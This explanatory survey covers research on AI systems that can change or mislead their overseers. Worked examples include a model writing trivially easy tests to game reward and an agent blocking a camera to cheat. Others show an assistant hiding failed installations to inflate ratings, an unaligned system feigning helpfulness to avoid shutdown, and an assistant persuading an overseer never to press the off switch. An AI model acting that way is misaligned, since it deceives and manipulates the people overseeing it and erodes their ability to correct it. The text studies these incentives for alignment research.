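- **Coding.** A language model wrote tests and then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. The new method earned less reward in training but produced better code, as judged by separate tests.
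- **Loans.** A model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. Ordinary training taught it to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone. With the new method, nationality had no effect on its decisions.
- **A monitored game.** A simulated agent could block a camera in order to score twice. In the released data, which Heath (2026) re-examined in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the one trained with the new method never did.

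The approval must not come from observed outcomes. In the two-reader example, suppose the assistant has thirty days left with a local-news reader. Showing politics today loses 0.2 approvals on average but has a 0.1 chance of creating a politics reader, who gives 0.9 approvals a day instead of 0.6. If the developer estimates later usefulness by running a fixed assistant that gives each reader their favourite topic, today's political story gains

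$$0.1 \times 29 \times (0.9 - 0.6) = 0.87$$

approvals, and changing the reader pays again. An editor who sees no benefit in the change would add nothing for it, and the assistant would show local news. Farquhar and colleagues saw the same failure in the loan task, where the hidden use of nationality returned once approval depended on the decisions of a frozen model.

The method can't prevent tricks that take only one step. Training still rewards a flattering reply that earns an immediate thumbs-up, so the method wouldn't fix most of what the chatbots learned in therapy conversations. The system can also still gain by misleading the overseer about the current action. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) addresses flattery separately, by constraining training so that a model doesn't agree with users more than it did before.

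Another drawback is that a system can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go program that won with a move experts at first took for a mistake. They present the method as preparation for systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

A real overseer's approval will also be imperfect. Heath replaced the game's perfect approval with a learned model of it. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath's training runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so longer training might close much of the gap or bring the cheating back.

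## What should a system optimise when it can change its overseer's standards?

Even if training taught a system to maximise exactly the objective its developer chose, the developer would still have to choose one, which is hard when the system can change what people approve of. Suppose a user asks an assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for junk food. A month later, she tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant can follow only one request. If it spent the month soothing her worries about her health, because reassured users give better ratings, it also helped to cause the second request.

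*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to introduce a model in which a person's standards can change and the system can change them.

### A reward function for each state of mind

An ordinary Markov decision process has one reward function. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has one for each evaluative state a person can be in:

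$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, \{R_\theta\}_{\theta\in\Theta} \rangle.$$

$S$ is the set of states of the outside world, $A$ is the set of actions, and $\Theta$ is the set of evaluative states. An evaluative state $\theta$ includes everything about a person that affects their judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition function $T(s',\theta' \mid s,\theta,a)$ gives the probability of the next world state $s'$ and evaluative state $\theta'$, so one action can change both. $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ is the reward that a person in state $\theta$ would give to action $a$ when it leads from $s$ to $s'$.

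People can judge situations in which their own state would be different. A sober person can say what a friend should do if that person later gets drunk and demands their car keys. The model therefore contains two verdicts from the same person on handing over the keys, one given when sober and one when drunk.

A modeller could instead treat the evaluative state as one more fact about the world and use a single reward function, $R(s,\theta,a)$. But someone would still have to decide how much reward to give for handing keys to a drunk person. Using the drunk person's own verdict means deciding that the current self always counts. Carroll and colleagues prove that any dynamic-reward process can be converted into an ordinary one by putting the full history into the state and giving the entire score at the end. The modeller still has to choose how to score whole histories before making this conversion.

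They call a process normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every evaluative state the person could reach.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. Bob's two states give these rewards:

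| Who judges | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Bob originally wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but once he believes them, he wants it always to show them. The process is therefore normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the system maximises total reward, and Bob judges each step by the standards he has at that step. He starts with his original standards, so the system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory and gains 100 for each later one.

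| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Convert Bob, judged at each step | Convert Bob, judged by original Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over $H$ steps, converting Bob earns $100H - 200$ and doing nothing earns $10H$, so converting him is optimal when $H \geq 3$. No mixture of the two actions does better.

A defender of this objective could say that converted Bob really is satisfied, and that original Bob would have rated conversion far below −100 if it were so terrible. Carroll and colleagues reply that converted Bob could then raise his own ratings to reverse the result, and the two could go on giving more and more extreme ratings forever. Adding up their ratings makes sense only if a point means the same to both, and nobody has shown that it does.

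The objective can also favour influencing a person who prefers inaction both before and after the change. In another of their examples, the person originally scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but once altered scores them at 25 and 20. Over two steps, inaction both times earns 10, while influence followed by inaction earns 25. The system changes the person only because the altered person scores both actions higher.

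Whether the influence seems wrong also depends on facts outside the model. Carroll and colleagues use the same rewards and transitions for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa, as for Bob. A digital trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes when tired but wants when energised. Many people would favour the nudge but object to converting Bob. Any rule based only on these rewards and transitions must treat the two cases alike.

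### How far ahead should a system look?

The system leaves Bob alone when its horizon is one or two steps, which suggests that a short horizon is safer. It can be safer partly because a system can't learn a form of influence that takes twenty steps if training counts only ten.

A short horizon can also end before the gains from influence exceed the initial loss. Converting Bob loses 110 points at the first step, compared with leaving him alone, and gains 90 at each later step. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem for cases with two evaluative states, no randomness and a change that the system can't undo, where each step's reward comes from the person's state at that step. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the change than any policy could earn without it, influence is optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. This is because the loss from causing the change is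 fixed, while the gain grows with every step. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the same arithmetic applies.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) finds a similar threshold for a system that discounts the future instead of stopping at a fixed step. Each later round counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before. In its worked example, an adviser can give up 0.1 of approval now to make the user more reliant, which at first adds 0.1 to approval in every later round. This pays if

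$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} > 1,$$

or $\gamma > 1/2$. At $\gamma = 0.45$, the adviser always gives useful answers. At $\gamma = 0.55$, it spends two rounds cultivating influence, which rises from 0 to 0.10 and then 0.19, and then it stops because further gains are too small. The user remains reliant after it stops.

Clickbait is a case where a short horizon does worse. Suppose a trusting reader gives an honest headline 6 points and a clickbait one 8, but clickbait leaves them disillusioned, and they then give honest headlines 2 and clickbait 0. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait. Over two steps, starting with clickbait earns at most $8 + 2 = 10$, while starting with honest news earns up to $6 + 8 = 14$. A system with a longer horizon can take the loss of the reader's trust into account, which was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

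The same change could make slower influence worthwhile, such as getting users addicted. Influence can also be optimal only over a middle range of horizons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, leaving someone alone earns 1 point a step. Influencing them loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal for horizons of 6 to 15 steps but not for shorter or longer ones.

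Developers may not know over what horizon their system optimises. Suppose a recommender chooses each video by predicting how long the user will keep watching in that session, and its developer repeatedly retrains the predictor on the results. At each step, the recommender compares only the options for the next video. But Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate and the environment is stable, this process converges on the policy that maximises watch time over the whole session.

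### Influence compared with what?

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with an inaction policy, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$, under which the system never does anything. A policy $\pi$ influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their evaluative state could take:

$$P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) \neq P(\theta_0,\dots,\theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

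An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy under it influences the person. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, this includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, a system rewarded only for acting unpredictably would get no extra reward for converting Bob to conspiracy theories, but it would still influence him because it would show him conspiracy theories about half the time.

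The meaning of inaction is often unclear. Researchers studying social media feeds have compared them with chronological feeds, other recommenders, random posts and no platform, and the choice of comparison affects how much influence they find. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomised study in which people who deactivated Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Facebook influenced these people compared with having no platform, but might not have compared with a rival feed that polarised them equally. For a chatbot, inaction could mean silence or the user asking a different chatbot.

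What would happen without the system may also be bad. Suppose Bob's friends are about to convert him anyway. By this definition, an assistant influences Bob if it keeps him out of the conspiracy by showing him good evidence, but not if it does nothing and his friends convert him. The definition is still useful for detecting change, but we can't use it to tell whether the change was harmful. This becomes a problem when a system's objective is based on treating what would have happened without it as the ideal.

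### Objectives that follow changing standards

An objective has to specify which version of the overseer's standards applies to each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and six of them can reward a system for changing people in ways they may not want. Real-time, final and myopic reward all use standards that the system may already have changed.

**Real-time reward** scores each step using the person's state at that step, as in the first Bob calculation. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over many steps have roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at the time.

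**Final reward** scores the whole history by the standards the person holds at the end. The system can choose those standards by changing the person, which weakens the usual reason to trust hindsight. Converting Bob scores higher even over a single step, earning 100 by converted Bob's standards, while doing nothing earns 10 by original Bob's. Training a language model on ratings that people give after reading a reply resembles this objective if each word is treated as a step, because the model can gain by persuading the reader before they rate the reply. If each reply is one step, the training is closer to myopic reward.

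**Myopic reward** uses the person's current state and ignores later steps. It protects original Bob but keeps showing conspiracy theories to a Bob who arrives already converted. It also favours clickbait as long as the reader is trusting.

### Objectives that keep old standards

**Initial reward** scores every step by the standards the person had at the start. A developer who learns a user's preferences once and then trains a system on them is using roughly this objective. The system gains nothing by making the person's standards easier to satisfy, but it may prevent welcome change. If a therapy user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the user would soon have begun to question them. If the system first meets Bob after his conversion, its best policy is to keep him converted, and to convert him again if he recovers by chance.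 Retraining on his current preferences may not help, since converted Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories.

Optimising initial reward can lead a system to turn someone into a person who hates the result. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry makes him unhappy. He does not pursue it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates it at −10 per step. His original self still wants him to write, so under initial reward the assistant keeps encouraging him for as long as he lives. Because initial reward ignores his new preferences, the assistant gains nothing from the change itself, but it can still change his preferences while pursuing something the old ones value.

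**Natural-shift reward** is meant to avoid freezing people in their starting state. It scores each step by the states the person would probably have been in without the system, much like the path-specific objectives described earlier. If a therapy user would have outgrown an unhealthy belief anyway, the objective credits that change. But it ignores any improvement that only the system could bring about, and it doesn't help the poet. He would have remained an ambitious non-poet without the assistant, so the objective still scores every step by his ambition.

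**Privileged reward** uses one state of the person, selected as the right judge, such as a calmer and better-informed version of them. This gives good results if the selection is good, but making the selection already assumes an answer to the question of which standards should count. If the developer selects the poet's ambition, the outcome is again a miserable poet.

### Objectives that recommend doing nothing

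**Constrained real-time reward** picks the policy with the highest real-time reward among those that leave the natural course of the person's evaluative state unchanged. This rules out converting Bob, but it also rules out tutoring that gets a bored student to enjoy mathematics.

The eighth objective allows influence if every version of the person would accept it. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

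$$\mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi) \geq \mathrm{EU}_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta,$$

where $\mathrm{EU}_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged by state $\theta$. Among these policies, **ParetoUD** chooses one that no other can improve on for one state without making it worse for another. It never has to compare one state's points with another's. For Bob, each conspiracy theory costs 110 points by his original judgement, compared with doing nothing, so only inaction passes.

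| Objective | Bob, starting unconverted | The reluctant poet | Clickbait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Convert him | Encourage him until the last step | News |
| Myopic | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait until the reader is disillusioned |
| Initial | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
| Natural-shift | Leave him alone | Encourage him | Clickbait |
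| Privileged | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state | Depends on the chosen state |
| Constrained | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |

The last two objectives avoid the bad outcomes in these examples, but they do so by choosing inaction every time (in the clickbait case, honest news counts as inaction). Inaction always passes ParetoUD's first test, but it fails the second if another policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none. Kanwal and Tran's objection that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD, making the objective trivial, is therefore too strong. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor the future cook and Taylor the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both of them, and Taylor now, think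 that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD therefore recommends a push towards either career.

The practical complaint is still a good one, and Carroll and colleagues concede that ParetoUD may often leave inaction as the only option. The system's behaviour must be acceptable to the user in every state the system could produce. If some trick could make a user reject all help, the system would have to satisfy that version of the user too, even if it never used the trick.

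These comparisons assume that the developer knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. Real developers have to estimate both, but better estimates would not resolve the disagreement between the two Bobs.

### Which changes are legitimate?

Philosophers have long disagreed about how a person should choose when the choice will change their values. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit contrasted acting on one's present aims with doing what is best for one's life as a whole. He also doubted that anyone could judge a life from outside time, since every judgement happens at some moment in it. An assistant that follows a person's present aims resembles one that optimises initial reward, especially if it updates those aims whenever it makes a new plan.

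Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that people should take a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves. If the two Bobs get equal weight, converting him to a conspiracy theory averages 0 points and doing nothing averages −45, so the system should convert him. It should do nothing only if original Bob gets more than about 65% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who chooses new weights at every decision may keep abandoning their plans.

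*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) applies this idea to personal assistants. A system that learns only from past preferences gives no weight to users' future selves, and it may keep users from experiences that help people grow. The paper proposes updating the system's model of the user quickly, which could partly prevent lock-in. This would help someone whose values changed for reasons unrelated to the system, but it would do little for converted Bob, because a fast-updating model would soon learn that he wants conspiracy theories.

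Another approach is to ask the person whether the change was good. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein argued in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if people later judge that it left them better off. Converting Bob passes this test. Pettigrew later proposed a stricter test, which requires the person to agree both before and after the change. Converting Bob fails it. ParetoUD extends this stricter test to long sequences of actions.

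A developer also has to tell a real change from an inconsistent answer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines people's unstable judgements about who should receive a kidney. If someone's later answers reflect better-formed views, a developer could give them more weight, but if the answers vary at random, a method that tolerates noise would suit better. To choose between these methods, the developer needs to know why the answers changed. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, for example, moral ratings still differed two weeks after the chatbot conversations. That persistence makes noise a less likely explanation, but it doesn't make the change legitimate.

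Some critics think the target itself is wrong. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the common view that an aligned system is one that satisfies people's preferences, and lists preference change among that view's problems. Kanwal and Tran keep a role for preferences but add limits on how a system may change them. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary urges to goals, identity and lasting values. Their coherence constraint limits the total conflict between these layers over time:

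$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t,s_t) \leq \varepsilon_{\text{coh}},$$

where $D_{\text{coh}}$ measures how far the layers favour incompatible actions in situation $s_t$, $\gamma$ is a discount factor and $\varepsilon_{\text{coh}}$ is the amount of conflict allowed. A second constraint limits how much the person would regret the whole history when judging it from their final state.

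These constraints could protect a user whose feed satisfies their urges at the expense of their values. But a thoroughly converted Bob could satisfy both constraints, since all his layers may now agree and he has no regrets. Kanwal and Tran also want to keep people's beliefs grounded in evidence and to limit manipulation, and Bob's protection would depend mostly on those requirements. A developer would then need a definition of manipulation that distinguishes Bob's system from Diana's trainer.

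Nora Ammann, a researcher who studies how values change, looks for that distinction in how the change happens. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* and an accompanying series of essays, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Ammann compares a man who learns to love jazz by going to concerts with a woman who learns to love it in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up with the same harmless taste, so the objection to the cult must concern how she acquired it. Ammann suggests that a change is more legitimate if the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it. Someone who comes to love jazz because a recommender kept playing it falls somewhere between the two.

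This criterion separates Diana from Bob if she chose the trainer and can easily turn it off, while he never agreed to anything and can't find the settings. But people sometimes have good reason to choose a change they can't stop halfway, and someone can freely take a series of small steps towards values they would have rejected at the start. Carroll and colleagues' model also can't fully express the criterion, because its reward functions score actions and their results but not the change from one evaluative state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding judgements of such changes. To apply Ammann's test, a modeller would also have to represent the person's power to stop or redirect the system, which a dynamic-reward process leaves out because only the system makes decisions in it.

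## When must the overseer be modelled as a second agent?

A dynamic-reward process treats the overseer as part of the environment, not as a person who decides to check a claim, withhold a rating or press a stop button. A modeller can often do this, but not if the overseer's way of responding depends on how the system behaves.

Suppose a user of the news assistant can't check its summaries, so she approves each one with a probability equal to her estimate that it is accurate. Half the summaries are confident and are right 90% of the time. The other half are hedged and are right 50% of the time. She has learned these rates from experience, so she approves 70% of summaries overall. A model that treats her as part of the environment holds the two rates constant, so it predicts 90% approval if the assistant sounds confident every time. This may be correct for a week. But once she learns that confident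 summaries are now right only 70% of the time, her approval rate falls back to the original 70%.

To predict this, the modeller must give the user a goal and beliefs about the summaries and how the assistant writes them. The modeller needs a second agent if the system's policy affects the overseer's rating rule soon enough to change the answer. An overseer who would follow the same rule whatever the system did can remain part of the environment, however complicated the rule is.

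### Assistance games

The standard model with two agents is the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The human and the robot share the reward

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta),$$

where $s$ is the state of the world, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions, and $\theta$ describes what the human wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches her act.

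In their example, a paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the human and a staple $1-\theta$, and the robot initially considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so the human slightly prefers staples.

| Human makes | Value | Robot then makes | Value | Total |
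|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

If she were working alone, she would make two staples. With the robot watching, she does better to make one of each, which gives up 0.02 in reward but shows the robot that her preference is weak. In the best solution, she does this whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The reward has no term for teaching or learning, but she benefits from teaching and the robot benefits from learning because they share the same reward.

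Because $\theta$ never changes during the game, an assistance game can represent a system that influences what a person believes or does, but not one that changes what she wants, as Bob's system does.

The best solution also assumes that the two players can agree on their policies in advance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption and let both players learn over many rounds. They prove that the pair can approach at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the best joint policy's reward, and that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable. The shortfall per round from this 63% level shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The guarantee also requires the human to follow a particular learning algorithm, which real users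 won't do.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that exponentially reduces the computation needed to solve these games and doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational. In the method's solutions to larger games, the human still taught and the robot still interpreted her actions as teaching.

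### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, apply the same idea to oversight. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she can tell which. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she judges perfectly, she allows the good actions and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth

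$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6.$$

If the robot's model treats her answer as random, this advantage disappears. Suppose she allows the action with probability $q$, whether it is good or bad. Waiting is then worth $2q$, which is never more than acting at once is worth. Oversight is valuable only because her answer depends on the action's value. A modeller can represent that dependence with an arrow from the action's value to her answer and doesn't need a second agent as long as the robot can't change how she judges.

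Real overseers make mistakes. If she gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, waiting is worth

$$6(1-e) - 4e = 6 - 10e.$$

At an error rate of 20%, the expected value of waiting is 4. At 40%, it is 2, the same as acting at once, and above 40% the robot serves the overseer better by ignoring her. When good and bad actions have equal stakes, a robot that expects its action to be good should wait only if the overseer's error rate is below the action's chance of being bad. A robot that is 95% sure its action is good should therefore not wait for an overseer who errs more than 5% of the time.

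A robot is sometimes right to ignore the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But a robot that is wrongly 95% sure would ignore the human based on the same calculation. Designers can't solve this by making every robot extremely uncertain, because a robot with no idea what people want can't propose useful actions.

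These calculations assume that every mistake is equally likely, but people probably make more mistakes in close cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any pattern of human error and any belief the robot might have, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

### When the system can change the error rate

If the robot shares the human's reward, it gains by helping her judge well. Cutting her error rate from 20% to 10% raises the value of waiting by 1, so an explanation that achieves this is worth up to 1 in time and effort. But Mitchell and colleagues fear that long use of AI agents erodes people's ability to supervise them. If her error rate rose to 45%, waiting would be worth 1.5, and the robot would do better to act without her. A model that held her error rate at 20% would leave out this change and give the robot no reason to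 prevent it.

A system that earns reward for approval has a different incentive. Suppose it can persuade the overseer to allow a share $m$ of the bad actions, while she still allows all the good ones. Then

$$\text{approval} = 0.6 + 0.4m, \qquad \text{value to her} = 6 - 4m.$$

Complete persuasion raises the overseer's approval from 60% to 100% but lowers the value to her from 6 to 2, which is what she would get without an off switch. The switch still works and the system would obey it, but she never presses it. The off-switch result therefore doesn't apply to a system that has learned in training to maximise ratings, unless those ratings reliably reflect what the overseer wants.

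### An overseer who sees only part of what happened

Overseers can also judge badly because they see too little. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies training on ratings from people who can't see everything a system did. In a simplified version of its main example, an assistant tries to install a program, and the overseer sees only a log. The installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, not trying 0, a visible failure −3, and a hidden failure −4 because it is harder to repair. If the log is empty, the overseer thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, so she scores the log at −1.

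| Assistant's policy | True average | Average according to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hide errors | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Training on her scores favours hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where a system looks better by making the overseer overestimate it more. A system can also sacrifice real value to stop the overseer from underestimating it, which they call overjustification. They compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan the next step. They prove that if what happened fully determines what the overseer sees, a policy trained on her scores must show at least one of these faults whenever it is worse than the true optimum.

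This model holds the overseer's 25% estimate constant. If she learned that the assistant hid every failure, she would score an empty log at −4, and hiding errors would average 1.0 in her ratings too. Lang and colleagues confirm that the gap disappears if the overseer knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly, though they consider this unrealistic. In this example, partial knowledge can be enough, because hiding errors loses its advantage once she thinks an empty log has more than a 75% chance of concealing a failure. But even if a developer knows exactly what she believes, her ratings may not show what she wants, because she gives the same rating to outcomes that look the same to her.

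Withholding information can also be benign. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) ask whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goal would ever hide something from her. In one of their examples, a user asks which versions of a program she can install. Suppose there are five, but only two work with her other software, and the assistant knows which two but can't send her a message. If it shows all five, she has a 40% chance of choosing one that works. If it hides the three that don't work, she is certain to choose one that does. A user who knows that the assistant filters the list this way learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant could send messages without penalty and she always understood them, it wouldn't need to hide anything.

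Another of their examples compares a long manual with a short summary. A command has two settings, one worth 0 and the other worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. The manual gives the exact values, while the summary identifies only the better setting. Under a common model of human error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake, the user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary's advantage is small and depends on that error model being right.

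Emmons and colleagues also prove that someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs when the assistant withholds information, though she may be less certain. A user who doesn't know the policy has no such guarantee, and she can't tell whether the assistant is filtering information to help her or hiding an error.

Partial information can also give a well-meaning assistant a reason to bypass its overseer. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations of versions are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

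| User's computer | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, a user with version 1 should refuse and a user with version 2 should agree, for an average of 1. The pair does better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could make the right decision every time, for an average of 2, and it could always defer to her. But Garber and colleagues prove that in some games, giving the human more information, or adding a limited way to communicate, makes the best policy defer less often.

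### "I think that you think"

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) describes a system that can't see the full state of the world and keeps a probability for each possible state. A POMDP has to treat other people's actions as noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, proposed the interactive POMDP, which adds the other agent's beliefs and goals to the state.

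They illustrate the difference with a game in which one door hides a prize worth 10 and the other a tiger worth −100. A player can listen for growls, which come from the wrong side 15% of the time. Two growls from the left make the player 97% sure that the tiger is there, so opening the right-hand door is worth 6.7 on average. A second player might also open a door between the growls, which would move the tiger to a random side. If the first player treats this as noise with a 20% chance of occurring, the player is only 95% sure after two growls, and opening the door is worth 4.8. But a rational second player wouldn't risk opening a door after one growl, so a first player who works this out can stay 97% sure.

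At level 0 of an interactive POMDP, the news assistant tracks only the world, such as whether a story is true, and treats the user's ratings as noise. At level 1, it also tracks what the user believes about the story. At level 2, it tracks what she thinks the assistant believes or is trying to do. Level 2 matters if she suspects the assistant of flattery and gives its praise less weight, like the forewarned user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

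The levels can continue forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that in general only approximate solutions are computable. Even a few levels take a lot of computation, because the system has to work out another agent's best plan to predict it, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly. With three actions and two possible observations, there are 27 plans for two steps, 2,187 for three and about 14 million for four. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the computation needed to track nested beliefs by sampling them, in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, but this doesn't reduce the number of plans.

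A modeller therefore needs a reason to stop adding levels. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) proposes adding a level only while the improvement exceeds a fixed threshold. For human overseers, extra levels probably stop helping early, because people don't reason very deeply about each other. According to *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025), most adults can handle second- and third-order beliefs, but their performance drops sharply at the fourth order. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reports that in a negotiation game, the benefits fell off after three levels, including when the other player was human. In tasks with more complex payoffs, people sometimes struggled with the second level.

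This evidence would allow a third level for a careful negotiator. Level 1 is probably enough for someone who rates a summary in a few seconds, or level 2 if they have reason to suspect the assistant's motives. The argument depends on human limits, so it doesn't apply when the overseer is another AI system.

### Deception and shutdown with two decision-makers

A multi-agent influence diagram extends the causal influence diagram by giving each agent its own decisions and utilities. *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) uses such diagrams to define deception without referring to beliefs or intentions. In its main example, an AI system is aligned or unaligned with equal probability, and only the system observes which. It chooses whether to help people, and an overseer then decides whether to shut it down. The overseer gets 1 for leaving an aligned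 system on or shutting down an unaligned one, and −1 otherwise. The system gets 10 for staying on and −10 for being shut down. An aligned system also gets 1 for helping and −1 for not helping, while an unaligned system gets −1 for helping and 1 for not helping.

Suppose the overseer shuts down only systems that don't help. An unaligned system then gets $-1 + 10 = 9$ by helping and $1 - 10 = -9$ by not helping, so both types help and the overseer never shuts anything down. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone. The overseer averages 0, compared with 1 if she could see the system's type.

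The definition of deception has three parts, all of which hold here:

- The system has an incentive to influence the overseer's decision. If it helped only when aligned, she would shut it down half the time.
- The influence works only through what she can infer about the system's type. If she could see the type, nothing the system did would change her decision.
- She acts differently from how she would act if she could see the type.

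Under this definition, a system can't have an incentive to deceive an overseer about something she observes directly. The definition includes deception as a side effect and cases in which a system denies someone information that it doesn't have itself, so meeting it doesn't show that a system planned to deceive. The equilibrium also depends on the share of systems that are unaligned, because if more than half were unaligned and every system helped, the overseer would do better to shut them all down.

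Carey uses a related family of diagrams, called shutdown games, to work out when an off switch keeps people safe. A system might ignore a shutdown instruction, influence whether the overseer gives it, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. Carey proves that the system won't harm the overseer if the system is obedient (it follows shutdown instructions) and cautious (it leaves no harm behind after shutting down), and the overseer is vigilant. Vigilance is a property of the overseer, so a developer can't guarantee it by testing the system alone. For example, a system could pass every test of obedience and still be unsafe because it flatters its overseer into trusting it.

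### Robots that expect people to adapt

Robot experiments provide some evidence that two-way models work better in practice. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm in clearing bottles from a table. The robot had information on which bottle was better to pick up first, but a user might steer towards the other. Its model assigned each user an adaptability $\alpha$, the probability that the user would switch to the robot's goal after recognising it. The robot estimated $\alpha$ from the user's joystick movements and incurred a penalty for each step on which they disagreed.

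Suppose the better bottle is worth 4 points more, each step of disagreement subtracts 1 point, and the robot insists until the user switches. Disagreement then lasts $1/\alpha$ steps on average. If the user's $\alpha$ is 0.5, insisting loses 2 points, so it is worthwhile. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, insisting loses 10 points, and the robot should give way.

The robot with the two-way model performed the task significantly better than one that followed each user's preference, and users still trusted it. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports the same pattern in two other settings, carrying objects together and moving around people. A robot that ignored the user scored highest on the task by definition, because it always went for the better bottle, but users trusted it less. The two-way model gained much of that performance without losing trust.

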